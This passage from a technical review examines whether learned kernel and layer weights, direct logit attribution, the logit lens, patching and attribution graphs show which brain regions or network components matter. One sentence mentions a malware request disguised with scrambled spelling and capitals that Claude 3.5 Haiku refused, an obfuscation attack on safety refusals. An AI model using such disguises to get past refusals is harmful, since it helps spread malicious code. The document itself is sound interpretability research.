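The left amygdala has by far the largest weight under l1 MKL, more than twice that of the next region. It isn't in the top 15 with the elastic net, so its weight there is at least 16 times smaller. The right hippocampus, third under l1, ranks first with the elastic net. The two top-15 lists share seven regions, whereas two random lists would share about two. The rankings therefore have something in common, but not enough to support a claim about a particular region, such as that the left amygdala is the most informative.

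Correlation between regions is a likely reason for the disagreement. The amygdala lies next to the hippocampus, and smoothing the scans, a standard step that Mourão-Miranda and colleagues also took, blurs the boundaries between neighbouring regions. They suggest that information about dementia is spread over the whole brain, because the models that used every region did best.

Accuracy doesn't show which ranking to believe. The elastic net was five percentage points more accurate than l1, but that is a difference of about five people out of 100. The plain sum did better than both, and it weights every kernel equally, so it doesn't rank them.

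The elastic net kept more regions than l1 on all three datasets, including 116 against 59 for predicting age. This contradicts the abstract's claim that it produces "sparser, more interpretable models". If its models are easier to interpret, it is because the elastic net shares weight among correlated regions.

### A theorem about rankings

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn the problem of duplicates into a theorem about any method that ranks features. They define three properties:

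- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher attribution in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for some pair of correlated features, j and k, training can produce a model A in which j has the higher attribution and a model B in which k does. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof is short:

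1. A complete ranking must put either j above k or k above j.
2. Suppose it puts j above k. Since it is stable, it does so for model B too. But k has the higher attribution in B, so the ranking isn't faithful to B.
3. Suppose it puts k above j. By the same argument, it isn't faithful to A.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that models disagree, since one fixed ranking can't match models that rank features differently. The more useful part of the paper explains when models will disagree. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model that ranks them in the opposite order. A training method that treats the two features alike is just as likely to produce either model. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets using SHAP, a popular method for scoring input features, and found unstable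 rankings in 68% of them.

Their claim that the Lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, whatever the correlation, is too strong. If the target is the sum of two features with a correlation of 0.5, the Lasso with a small penalty keeps both and gives them equal weights.

The theorem defines stability as agreement across retrained models, but a component score describes one trained network. If two training runs produce networks that work differently, their attributions should differ too, and an auditor usually cares about the network that people will use. The theorem does not rule out a ranking of that network's components that is faithful, complete and the same for new prompts or different wording. Caraker and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what a class of models tends to learn.

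MKL can't avoid the problem this way if the aim is to learn about the brain or a disease. Its weights come from training, so repeating the study on new people means training a new predictor. Researchers who use MKL also tend to want conclusions about the data, and those conclusions shouldn't depend on the training run.

### Resampling and averaging

The simplest check on a weight is to see whether it reappears when the model is retrained. Rätsch and colleagues drew bootstrap samples, which are random samples of the training data with repeats allowed, and retrained the whole model on each. They counted how often each weight exceeded a small threshold, and called a weight significant if this happened more often than chance would explain, given how often weights exceeded the threshold overall.

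They tried this on artificial DNA containing two hidden seven-letter patterns, with 350 kernels for different positions and substring lengths. All the significant weights were in the right places, even when they replaced five of the seven letters in each pattern at random. When they replaced two letters or fewer, substrings of three and of four letters both seemed enough to recognise the patterns, but only the three-letter ones passed the test. The test therefore avoided false alarms but missed other informative kernels.

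On real splice sites, they had 1,110 kernels and only 5,000 training sequences. They warned that the weights might be overfitted, and preliminary tests with more data highlighted longer substrings and additional positions. Bootstrapping measures how much the weights vary from sample to sample, but it can't reveal an error that occurs in every sample, so the implausible weight on 12-letter substrings could easily have passed a bootstrap test.

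Stability selection (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) runs a sparse method on many resamples of the data and keeps the features selected in more than a set share of the runs, for at least one penalty strength. This removes features that were selected by chance, but it can also remove useful features that have duplicates. If every run selects one of two identical features, and each is selected in half the runs, a 60% cut-off removes both.

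In *An Importance Weighted Feature Selection Stability Measure*, Hamer and Dupont (2021) say that stability selection and similar methods increase stability only to a limited extent. They also show that weights can be unstable even when the selection is stable. In one of their examples, each run selected 20 features, and the selections agreed well, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But the 15 features selected most often had only about a quarter of the total importance. When they took importance into account, the score fell to 0.21.

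Stability can also be understated. Sechidis and colleagues show in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations* that the usual measures do this when features are redundant. If one run selects a feature and the next selects a near copy, the measures count a disagreement although little has changed. *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors* (2025) proposes reporting several stable models and stating which features are substitutes. If x₁ can replace x₂ and x₃ can replace x₄, the analyst would list all four combinations that take one feature from each pair. For correlated brain regions, this would be more accurate than a single ranking.

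The elastic net splits weight equally between duplicate kernels during training. Its penalty includes the squares of the norms, so an equal split gives the smallest penalty, as the last column of the first table shows. But if the analyst includes ten copies of a kernel, each gets a tenth of the weight, so an important kind of information can look minor because it appears many times. The elastic net also does nothing about noise cancelling, and it is still sensitive to scale.

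Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions. If half the models split the weight between two features 70:30 and the other half 30:70, the average is 50:50, and the features should be reported as tied. The number of models needed to separate two features depends on the true gap between their scores and on how much that gap varies from model to model. By their formula, it takes 11 models if the gap's standard deviation across models is twice its true size, and 271 if it is ten times. The average describes the typical model and may not fit any individual one. Averaging also preserves any error that all the models share, so it can't correct for scale or noise cancelling.

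### Measuring importance on the trained predictor

Instead of reading importance from the weights, Zien and colleagues measure it from the predictor's output. Their feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) works in two steps. For each value t of a feature, it takes the predictor's average output over the inputs that have that value:

q(t) = E[output | feature = t]

A feature's importance is the standard deviation of q(t) over the feature's values. If the average output is the same for every value, the importance is zero.

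FIRM deals with all four faults in simple cases. Exact duplicates get the same score because fixing the value of either one selects the same inputs. Changing metres to centimetres relabels the values of t but doesn't change the averages. In the noise-cancelling example, x₂ carries no information about the signal, so q(t) is constant and x₂ scores zero. A feature with zero weight can still get a high score if it correlates with features that the predictor uses.

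In brain imaging, researchers often use a transformation from Haufe and colleagues' paper for the same purpose. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* (2026) applied it because a model can give weight to sources that only help cancel noise. In a linear model with one output, the transformation scores each feature by its covariance with that output. For normally distributed features, this score matches FIRM's apart from sign and scale.

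However, these scores describe the data and can be misleading about the predictor. FIRM can score features the predictor never uses, which Zien and colleagues count as an advantage but which is a serious fault in an attribution. They also discuss an older measure, which multiplies the output's sensitivity to a feature by how much the feature varies. This measures the effect of changing that feature alone.

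The table shows both measures for two of the earlier examples. The signal, the noise and the features in the second example are all normally distributed with a variance of 1.

| Feature | Weight | FIRM | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal plus noise | 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Noise alone | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature the predictor uses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unused feature, correlated 0.9 with it | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

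A neuroscientist looking for brain regions related to a task would want the FIRM scores. Someone who wants to know how the predictor makes its decisions would need the sensitivities, because changing the noise feature alone changes the output, while changing the unused feature does not.

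## Learned weights on the layers of a neural network

Researchers have put learned weights on the layers of a neural network in two ways. A few have built networks in which every layer has its own kernel, which makes training a form of multiple kernel learning (MKL). More often, researchers take a pretrained model, add up its layers' outputs with learned weights, and train a small classifier on the sum. In both cases, people have read a large weight as a sign that the layer matters.

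### The neural tangent kernel

Treating a layer as a kernel requires a measure of similarity that comes from the network itself. Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the network's output on input x. It has one entry for each trained parameter, which gives how fast the output changes as that parameter changes. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

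Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, derive this from how a network learns. With squared error, a training step on an example x₁ with label y₁ moves the parameters by a small multiple of (y₁ − f(x₁))∇f(x₁). The output for any other input x then changes by the same multiple of (y₁ − f(x₁)) k(x, x₁). So the kernel k measures how much correcting the error on one input changes the prediction for another.

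In an ordinary network, the gradients change during training, and the kernel changes with them. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that, with suitable scaling, the kernel stays constant as the layers become infinitely wide. Each parameter barely changes, but there are so many that the output still changes. Training such a network to convergence is equivalent to kernel ridge regression, a standard kernel method with squared error.

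The kernel splits into a sum over layers because every entry of the gradient belongs to a parameter in some layer. For a network with a single number as input and one hidden layer of n neurons, f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢφ(wᵢx), the split is

k(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(wᵢx)φ(wᵢx′) + (1/n) Σᵢ aᵢ²φ′(wᵢx)φ′(wᵢx′)xx′

where φ is the neurons' activation function and φ′ is its slope. The output weights aᵢ produce the sum on the left, and the input weights wᵢ produce the one on the right.

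Dandi and Jacot (2021), in *Understanding Layer-wise Contributions in Deep Neural Networks through Spectral Analysis*, use this split to calculate each layer's share of the fall in training error. They prove that early layers contribute relatively more to learning functions that vary rapidly with the input. In a two-layer network, the cubic term of the kernel is nine times as large for the first layer as for the second, while the linear terms are equal. These shares describe how much each layer's parameters contribute to learning, but don't show which layers the trained network depends on.

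### One weight for each layer and class

Alemohammad, Babaei and colleagues (2021), in *NFT-K*, added learned weights to this picture. An ordinary multilayer network computes its class scores from the last hidden layer alone. In their "non-fungible tangent kernel" network, every hidden layer produces its own score for each class, and the network adds these up. For any one class, the total is

f(x) = Σₗ ωₗ (vₗ · hₗ(x)), with every ωₗ ≥ 0

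where hₗ(x) is the output of layer l, vₗ is a trained vector that turns it into a score, and ωₗ is the layer's weight for that class. A 10-layer network that recognises ten digits therefore has 100 layer weights.

In theory, training alternates between two steps. Gradient descent first trains the rest of the network with the weights ωₗ fixed, then updates the weights with the rest fixed and sets any negative weight to zero. If the layers are infinitely wide, training with fixed weights is kernel ridge regression on a weighted sum of kernels, so learning the weights is MKL. Each kernel kₗ is the tangent kernel of a whole network that ends at layer l, so it includes the parameters of every layer below, unlike the single-layer terms in Dandi and Jacot's split.

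The theorem that states this result has two slips in its formulas. The prediction should be

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y

where k(x, X) lists the similarities between x and the training inputs, K is the table of similarities among the training inputs, y lists the labels, I is the identity matrix and λ is the strength of the penalty. The printed version lacks the matrix inverse, which Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, include. With one training example, K = 2 and no penalty, the correct formula predicts 2 × ½ × y = y for that example. The printed one predicts 2 × 2 × y = 4y.

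The combined kernel should be

k(x, x′) = Σₗ ωₗ² kₗ(x, x′)

but the printed version has ωₗ in place of ωₗ². Multiplying a layer's score by ωₗ also multiplies its gradient by ωₗ, and the kernel is a product of two gradients. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 therefore give the kernels a ratio of 4 to 1, rather than 2 to 1. Neither slip affects the experiments, which used real networks.

Alemohammad and colleagues compared their design with plain networks of the same depth on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on film reviews labelled as positive or negative:

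| Data and depth | Accuracy, plain network | Accuracy, with layer weights | Layer weights equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 layers | 96.89% | 97.25% | 53.0% |
| MNIST, 20 layers | 97.22% | 95.23% | 45.5% |
| Film reviews, 5 layers | 86.73% | 86.40% | 50% |
| Film reviews, 10 layers | 86.31% | 86.70% | 45% |

They concluded that the weights make the network easier to interpret without reducing performance, although the 20-layer network lost two percentage points. Their main example was the digit 2 in the 10-layer network. Only layer 1 had any weight for it, so they inferred that the later layers contribute nothing to classifying a 2. The digits 4 and 9 had similar weights, except that layer 7 had weight only for 4. They concluded that layer 7 is critical for telling the two apart.

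### Testing that reading

The score for "2" depends only on layer 1, but the decision also depends on later layers. The network classifies an image as a 2 if that score is higher than the other nine, which later layers help to compute. Even a layer with zero weight for every class can affect the decision, because every layer above it works from its output.

Like kernel weights, the layer weights depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Doubling ωₗ and halving vₗ leaves every prediction unchanged, so in a finite network the weight alone doesn't show how much a layer adds. Noise cancelling is also possible, since layer 7 might have weight for 4 only because it corrects an error in another layer's score. To show that layer 7 separates 4s from 9s, one would have to remove its score and count how many more 4s the network mistakes for 9s.

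Another likely problem is that the kernels for adjacent layers are so similar that the split of weight between them is close to arbitrary. Networks that end at layers 6 and 7, for example, have six layers in common, so their kernels probably resemble each other. Liu and colleagues tested the shallowest such pair, the kernels for one and two hidden layers, on data they simulated from the one-layer kernel. The average prediction errors were 0.06294 and 0.06295.

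About half of the weights were zero in all four networks, but even these zeros may have little to do with the data. Alemohammad and colleagues drew the networks' starting values from a normal distribution centred on zero. If they drew the layer weights the same way, the rule against negative weights would have set about half of them to zero at the start. A weight can also get stuck at zero. While ωₗ is zero, the gradient for vₗ is zero too, so vₗ stops changing, and ωₗ can grow again only if the layer's current score happens to help.

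Alemohammad and colleagues report no repeat runs, so we can't tell whether digit 2 would still rely on layer 1 if the network were retrained with different random starting values. The 10-layer network's advantage on MNIST is only 36 of the 10,000 test images, and another run could easily reverse it.

The link to MKL is also loose, because the theorem requires infinitely wide layers and these networks had 128 or 256 neurons per layer. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* that infinitely wide networks don't learn features the way real ones do. Even with 10,000 neurons per layer, Liu and colleagues' trained networks had errors of 0.207 and 0.192, about three times those of the matching kernels.

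Engel and colleagues do find kernels that track real networks, by computing them from the trained network. They test whether each kernel model ranks inputs by confidence in the same order as the network. They reject accuracy as a test of faithfulness because two models can be equally accurate and get different inputs wrong. The same objection applies to NFT-K, because a network with extra outputs may match a plain network's accuracy and still use its layers differently. Its layer weights therefore explain only the network with the extra outputs.

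### Mixing the layers of a pretrained model

ELMo, a language model from 2018, made learned mixing of layers popular. It has two recurrent layers, which process text word by word, on top of a layer that builds a vector for each word from its characters. For each new task, the user trains a classifier on a weighted sum of the layers:

h = γ Σₗ sₗ hₗ

Here hₗ is layer l's vector for a word, the weights sₗ are positive and sum to 1, and γ rescales the weighted sum. The language model stays fixed while the weights and the classifier train together.

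In MKL, each kernel has its own part of the predictor. With mixing weights, a single classifier takes the weighted sum of the layers as input, so every layer's information has to be in a form that suits that classifier. A layer that holds useful information in a different form may get a small weight. *VARAN* (Diatlova, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) calls this compression of the layers into one vector an information bottleneck.

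These weights also describe only what a new classifier takes from the layers, and the pretrained model would make the same predictions without them. At best, they show which information a layer holds, as a probe does.

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) applied mixing weights to the 24-layer version of BERT, a transformer. They used eight labelling tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and deciding which expressions refer to the same person. They took a higher weight on a layer as evidence that it contains more information about the task, and summarised each task by its weighted average layer, Σₗ l × sₗ, where sₗ is the weight on layer l.

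They also measured the layers' usefulness more directly. They trained one classifier on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the full model, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score.

Both measures put the tasks in the same general order, with parts of speech first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. But for many tasks, the largest improvements in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough for many easy examples, and that harder ones need later layers. The largest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score.

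The weights could still be right despite this disagreement, because the cumulative test measures only what each layer adds to the earlier ones. A late layer that repeats their information and adds a little more gets a low score, even if it is the best single layer. The weighted average of the layer numbers can also mislead. Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 give an average of 12, which suggests that the task relies mostly on the middle layers, even though no layer stands out. The weights were close to equal for two of the semantic tasks.

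The best evidence that mixing weights are stable comes from *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020), in which de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim trained classifiers on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. For both part-of-speech tagging and grammatical dependencies, the weights were mostly the same on two datasets from different genres. The weights also rose and fell smoothly from layer to layer, although the classifiers had no information about their order.

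De Vries and colleagues warn that the weights come only from the training data and may not reflect a layer's importance on new text. In their cumulative test, adding late layers sometimes lowered accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. Part-of-speech tagging results also varied more across word classes than a single peak suggests. Scores for adjectives and adverbs fell in later layers, while verb scores kept improving for longer than noun scores.

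### Comparing the weights with single layers

Speech research provides the most direct test. SUPERB, a benchmark of 15 speech tasks, feeds a weighted sum of a frozen model's layers into a small task-specific network. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used SUPERB to evaluate 33 models. The weighted sum usually beat the last layer alone, sometimes by a lot. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, a widely used speech model, it raised accuracy at recognising the intent of spoken commands from 58% to 92%.

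The benchmark produces a set of layer weights for every model and task, and researchers often interpret these weights as measures of each layer's importance. For example, Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues (2024) used them in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* to conclude that the 24-layer model WavLM Large represents speakers mainly in layers up to 12, and phonemes and meaning in later ones.

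Yang and colleagues found that in the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, the last layer's features were numerically tiny and its weight was extremely large. Yet the last layer of wav2vec 2.0 held little useful information. They inferred that the weights both compensated for differences in scale and selected informative layers. If one layer has features of typical size 0.1 and a weight of 0.5, and another has features of typical size 10 and a weight of 0.02, the second layer adds four times as much to the sum (0.2 against 0.05) despite its much smaller weight.

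They therefore rescaled every layer's features to a common size and trained the weighted sums again, which didn't affect task performance. Then they trained a separate task network on each odd-numbered layer alone, since testing every layer would have taken too many resources. They compared each layer's score with its weight. The table gives the rank correlations for the five tasks they tested, where 1 means weights and scores rank the layers identically and −1 means they rank them in opposite order.

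| Task | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Speech enhancement (removing noise) | 0.711 | Below 0.001 |
| Speaker identification | 0.494 | 0.007 |
| Phoneme recognition | 0.393 | 0.031 |
| Emotion recognition | 0.371 | 0.041 |
| Voice conversion | −0.693 | Below 0.001 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that layer weights are unreliable for interpreting a model. In both models they plotted for speaker identification, wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large, the layer with the largest weight was not the one that performed best on its own. The weights also did not change smoothly with depth, although single-layer performance did.

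Their statement that the weights "are not informative" is too strong, since four of the five correlations are positive and unlikely to be due to chance. But three of these are weak and imprecise. The p-values imply about 30 layers per task, and with that many, the true correlation for phoneme recognition could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.65.

In voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, the layers with the most weight tended to perform worst when used alone. The task needs features that carry the words but not the original speaker's identity. Yang and colleagues argue that mixing in layers rich in speaker information leaves traces of the original voice in the output. The best single layer beat the weighted sum in every model they tested on this task. For HuBERT Large, using that layer instead of the weighted sum reduced the distortion score from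 7.22 to 7.06.

A layer that does badly alone could still deserve a large weight in a mixture if it supplies something the others lack, so a layer's score on its own is an imperfect standard for its weight. Setting one layer's weight to zero in the trained mixture and measuring the drop in performance would test this directly. But complementary layers can't explain every failure. A mixture can put nearly all its weight on one layer, so when a single layer does better than the mixture, training hasn't found the weights that work best on new data. This also happened for some models in speaker identification and emotion recognition.

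The results also depend on the training settings. Changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, raised HuBERT Base's accuracy at speaker identification from 67% to 81%. Training runs with such different accuracies may well also learn different layer weights.

### Evidence from later work

Most of the later evidence is indirect. Diatlova and colleagues repeat the finding that weights don't track layer performance, but they cite earlier work for it rather than testing it again. Their experiments address a different weakness, which is that every input gets the same fixed weights. They trained a system that chooses new weights for each recording. With one model and a lightweight method of fine-tuning, it recognised emotions with 60% accuracy, against 52% for fixed weights and 48% for the last layer. However, their system also gives each layer its own classifier,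 so the gain may not come from the weights. Tenney and colleagues had already seen variation between inputs in BERT. In a sentence about a player who "smoked toronto", the early layers treated Toronto as a city, and later ones as a sports team.

The weights on individual layers are harder to trust when the layers are similar. Ashihara and colleagues compared the layers of WavLM directly and found that neighbouring layers in the base version were highly similar. *Selection of Layers from Self-supervised Learning Models for Predicting Mean-Opinion-Score of Speech* (2025) trained a separate predictor of speech quality on each layer it examined and found that, averaged over five runs, many layers performed almost equally well. When layers perform this similarly, a ranking of single layers means little, whether it is based on weights or on scores.

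The broad pattern has better support. *INSPIRE* (2026) measured how well each layer of HuBERT Large and WavLM Large could retrieve matching recordings. Retrieval by speaker worked best in the lower to middle layers, and retrieval by meaning in the middle to higher ones. This agrees with what Ashihara and colleagues inferred from the learned weights of WavLM Large, although they describe no correction for the scale of its features.

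Testing each layer separately avoids the competition between layers, but the result still depends on the classifier. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) tested 25 language models this way. A linear classifier identified a word's dictionary form best in the early layers, with accuracy falling from 0.9 to 0.3 in one model. In later layers, a small neural network recovered much more of this information than the linear classifier did. Both kinds of classifier could identify grammatical form, such as tense or number, about equally well at every depth. A mixture trained on that task would gain little by favoring any layer, but its weights would still have to sum to 1.

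### What layer weights are still good for

Learned layer weights were originally meant to combine layers for better predictions, and that use doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the weights. Yang and colleagues still recommend the weighted sum for most SUPERB tasks because it takes one training run instead of one per layer.

The weights can also support rough comparisons between tasks on the same model, such as whether grammar draws on earlier layers than coreference. The features should have a common scale, and the comparison should hold up across several training runs. Comparing the total weights of blocks of similar layers is safer than comparing single layers, because the total changes little when weight moves between near-duplicate layers.

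An analyst who can't test every layer might use the weights to decide which to test first. The shortlist should include some layers with low weights, since in voice conversion, picking the layers with the highest weights would have selected some of the worst ones.

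## Reading each component's direct contribution to the output

Direct logit attribution splits a model's own output into contributions from its components, based on what each one added to the final residual stream. It needs no extra training, whereas learned layer weights describe a classifier trained on top of the model.

### Splitting the logit difference

Since each logit is a sum of one term per component, so is the logit difference. Let o_c be the vector that component c adds to the residual stream at the last token position, counting the embedding as a component. Let u be a token's vector in the unembedding, and s the factor by which the last normalisation step divides the final vector. Then, apart from a constant in some models,

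logit difference = Σ_c (u_right − u_wrong) · o_c / s

Each term is one component's direct contribution. With s fixed at its value from the actual run, one run of the model is enough to compute every term.

If three components add 3, −2 and 1, the logit difference is 2. Dividing each contribution by this total gives shares of 150%, −100% and 50%. They sum to 100%, but a component can't be responsible for 150% of a decision in any ordinary sense. The shares also depend heavily on the total. If the last component added −0.9 instead of 1, the total would be 0.1, and the first component's share would rise from 150% to 3,000% even though its output hadn't changed. Ignoring the signs gives 50%, 33% and 17%, but this makes a component that opposes the right answer look like the second most helpful. It's safer to report the contributions in logits, with their signs.

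Even with the signed numbers, we can't tell why one component contributes −2. It might have its own evidence for the wrong answer, or it might be removing part of what the +3 component wrote.

### The running total after each layer

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers didn't exist. If the three components above were in successive layers, the readings would be 3, 1 and 2. Each layer's direct contribution is the change in the reading across that layer, as long as s stays the same. The lens usually recomputes s at each layer, so the change approximates the direct contribution.

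A low reading in a middle layer may mean that the layer doesn't hold the answer yet, or that it holds the answer in a form that the unembedding can't read and that later layers convert. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) addresses this by training a linear map for each layer so that the reading predicts the model's final output as well as possible. This makes it a kind of probe, so it can't show that later layers use the information it reads. Because each layer has its own map, the change between two readings also no longer measures any layer's contribution.

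*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) adapted these methods to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers while it is being trained. A reward model has a single vector in place of the unembedding, so its output is one number. For pairs of answers, Nadaf measured how far through the network the preferred answer's lead first reached half its final size. The average was 90% to 93% of the way through Skywork and 64% to 78% through ArmoRM, where it also varied much more between pairs. But the first crossing can be misleading because a running total can overshoot. In the example with readings of 3, 1 and 2, the total passes half its final value at the first layer, before two large changes.

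### Where direct contributions mislead

A component's direct contribution excludes its effects through later components. For example, some heads in GPT-2 small affect the output by steering later heads away from a repeated name, so their direct contributions are small.

For the same reason, the method favours late layers. The last MLP can affect the output only directly, so the method counts all of its influence, but an early component may act mostly through later ones, and the method misses that influence. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Tracing* that the length of the residual stream vector grows exponentially with depth in many models. In those models, later layers write larger vectors, which add to the bias because they tend to have larger dot products with any direction.

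Holding s fixed can also hide a component's effect. Suppose the final vector has two entries, component A writes (3, 0) and component B writes (0, 4). The normalisation divides the vector by its length, which is 5, and the logit difference is 5 times the first entry of the normalised vector. The logit difference is then 3, all of it credited to A. Without B, the length would be 3 and the logit difference would be 5, so B lowers the logit difference by 2 but has a direct contribution of zero. In a real model with a hundred or more components, removing one will usually change the length much less. An analyst can check for this effect by dropping the component's term from the sum and recomputing s.

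Finally, the method credits components for output that later components erase. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer transformer. Nearly all of the output of one head in layer 0 remained in the residual stream until the end of layer 1, but only 12% was left after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the early head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the six heads, 91% of it remained after layer 2. This shows that the six heads were responding to the early head's output, not writing its opposite by coincidence.

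They then wrote four prompts for which direct attribution gives the early head substantial credit. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom" rather than "top". When they replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its direct contribution to "bottom" over "top" hardly changed, so the head can't have computed the answer from the prompt. The same replacement strongly affected other heads with high direct scores on these prompts.

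Janiak and colleagues' result shows that a large direct contribution can have nothing to do with the prompt. They studied one head in one small model and chose words that lined up with its output, so we can't tell from their result how often this happens. Comparing the head's direct contributions on a clean and a corrupted prompt would expose the problem, because the difference would be close to zero. The same comparison would miss a head whose output depends on the prompt and is erased later. Janiak and colleagues recommend also using activation patching, which includes the effects of later components.

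### Direct scores against patching scores

Nadaf compared the two methods on both reward models. Each has 32 layers, and so 64 components if the attention heads of a layer count as one. For one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness, the top components in Skywork were completely different:

| Rank | By direct contribution | By patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MLP of layer 31 (5.60) | MLP of layer 0 (30.31) |
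| 2 | MLP of layer 30 (1.90) | MLP of layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | MLP of layer 29 (0.91) | Attention of layer 0 (6.09) |

Nadaf then computed the rank correlation between the sizes of the two scores across all 64 components:

| Pair of answers | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Each correlation is computed from a single pair of answers. Three of the six are statistically significant, all of them negative, but the test only compares components within that pair and can't show that another pair would give the same result. The pattern varies between pairs. On Skywork's correctness pair, for example, the largest patching effects came from the attention of layers 11, 9 and 14. The result also depends on the type of correlation. For ArmoRM's correctness pair, the ordinary correlation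 was 0.42 but the rank correlation was only 0.125, because a few extreme components dominate the ordinary one.

A component's direct contribution counts only what it adds to the output itself, while its patching effect also includes what it does through later components. The MLP of layer 0 can add almost nothing directly and still have a huge patching effect, because the input to every later layer includes its output. A direct contribution is therefore a poor estimate of a patching effect, but the disagreement doesn't show that either score is wrong.

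Patching also has problems here. The average reward gap between paired helpfulness answers was 6.4, but patching the MLP of layer 0 changed the reward by 30. Because the two answers contain different words, patching gives many positions the early-layer output for another word. Some of the effect may come from scrambling the text rather than from information about helpfulness.

Nadaf attributes the near-zero patching effects of late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the change. That can't be the reason for layer 31's MLP, since only the final normalisation comes after it. More likely, this MLP adds about the same amount to both answers. Its contribution to each answer would then be large, but patching it would change little.

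Direct attribution was very consistent in this study. For both models, the MLP of layer 31 was among the top ten components for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category Nadaf reported. In Skywork, any two of the top-ten lists for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity had a Jaccard index (the number of components in both lists divided by the number in either) of 0.82 to 1. Nadaf takes this as a sign that Skywork uses the same components for every kind of preference, but a method that favours late layers would produce similar lists even if the earlier processing were different.

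### Attribution graphs

Direct attribution covers only the last step because the earlier steps aren't sums. An MLP's output is not a sum of separate effects of its inputs, and the attention weights depend on the text. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic address this by building a replacement model in which the earlier steps are sums too.

A transcoder is a network trained to predict the outputs of a model's MLPs from their inputs, so that it can replace them. Its units, called features, far outnumber the MLPs' neurons, but only a few are active at a time, which makes each one easier to interpret. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token. The largest for Claude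 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

To build an attribution graph for one prompt, they:

1. Run the original model and fix its attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they took.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Add an error term at each layer and position, equal to the real MLP output minus the reconstruction.
4. Calculate how much each token embedding, active feature and error term directly contributes to each later feature and to the output logits. These contributions are the edges of the graph.
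5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.

After steps 1 to 3, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, just as a logit is. An attribution graph is therefore direct attribution applied to every active feature as well as to the output.

To measure influence in step 5, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. They then multiply the scaled edges along each path and add up the results. If feature B supplies 60% of a logit's input and feature A supplies half of B's, this path gives A a 30% influence on the logit. Ignoring signs avoids shares above 100%, but it treats contributions of −2 and +2 as equally influential. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes while losing around 20% of the explained behaviour.

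The error terms hold whatever the MLPs computed and the transcoder missed. They feed into later features but have no incoming edges, so the trace stops when it reaches one. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

### How closely the replacement matches the original

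With the error terms included, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the transcoder is good. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it.

A real test runs the replacement model without the error terms. With the best transcoder, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easiest cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives about 50%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement, 98.7%, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts about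 how AI agents use memory. Because the prompts and models differ, the gap between these figures is weak evidence of which transcoder is better.

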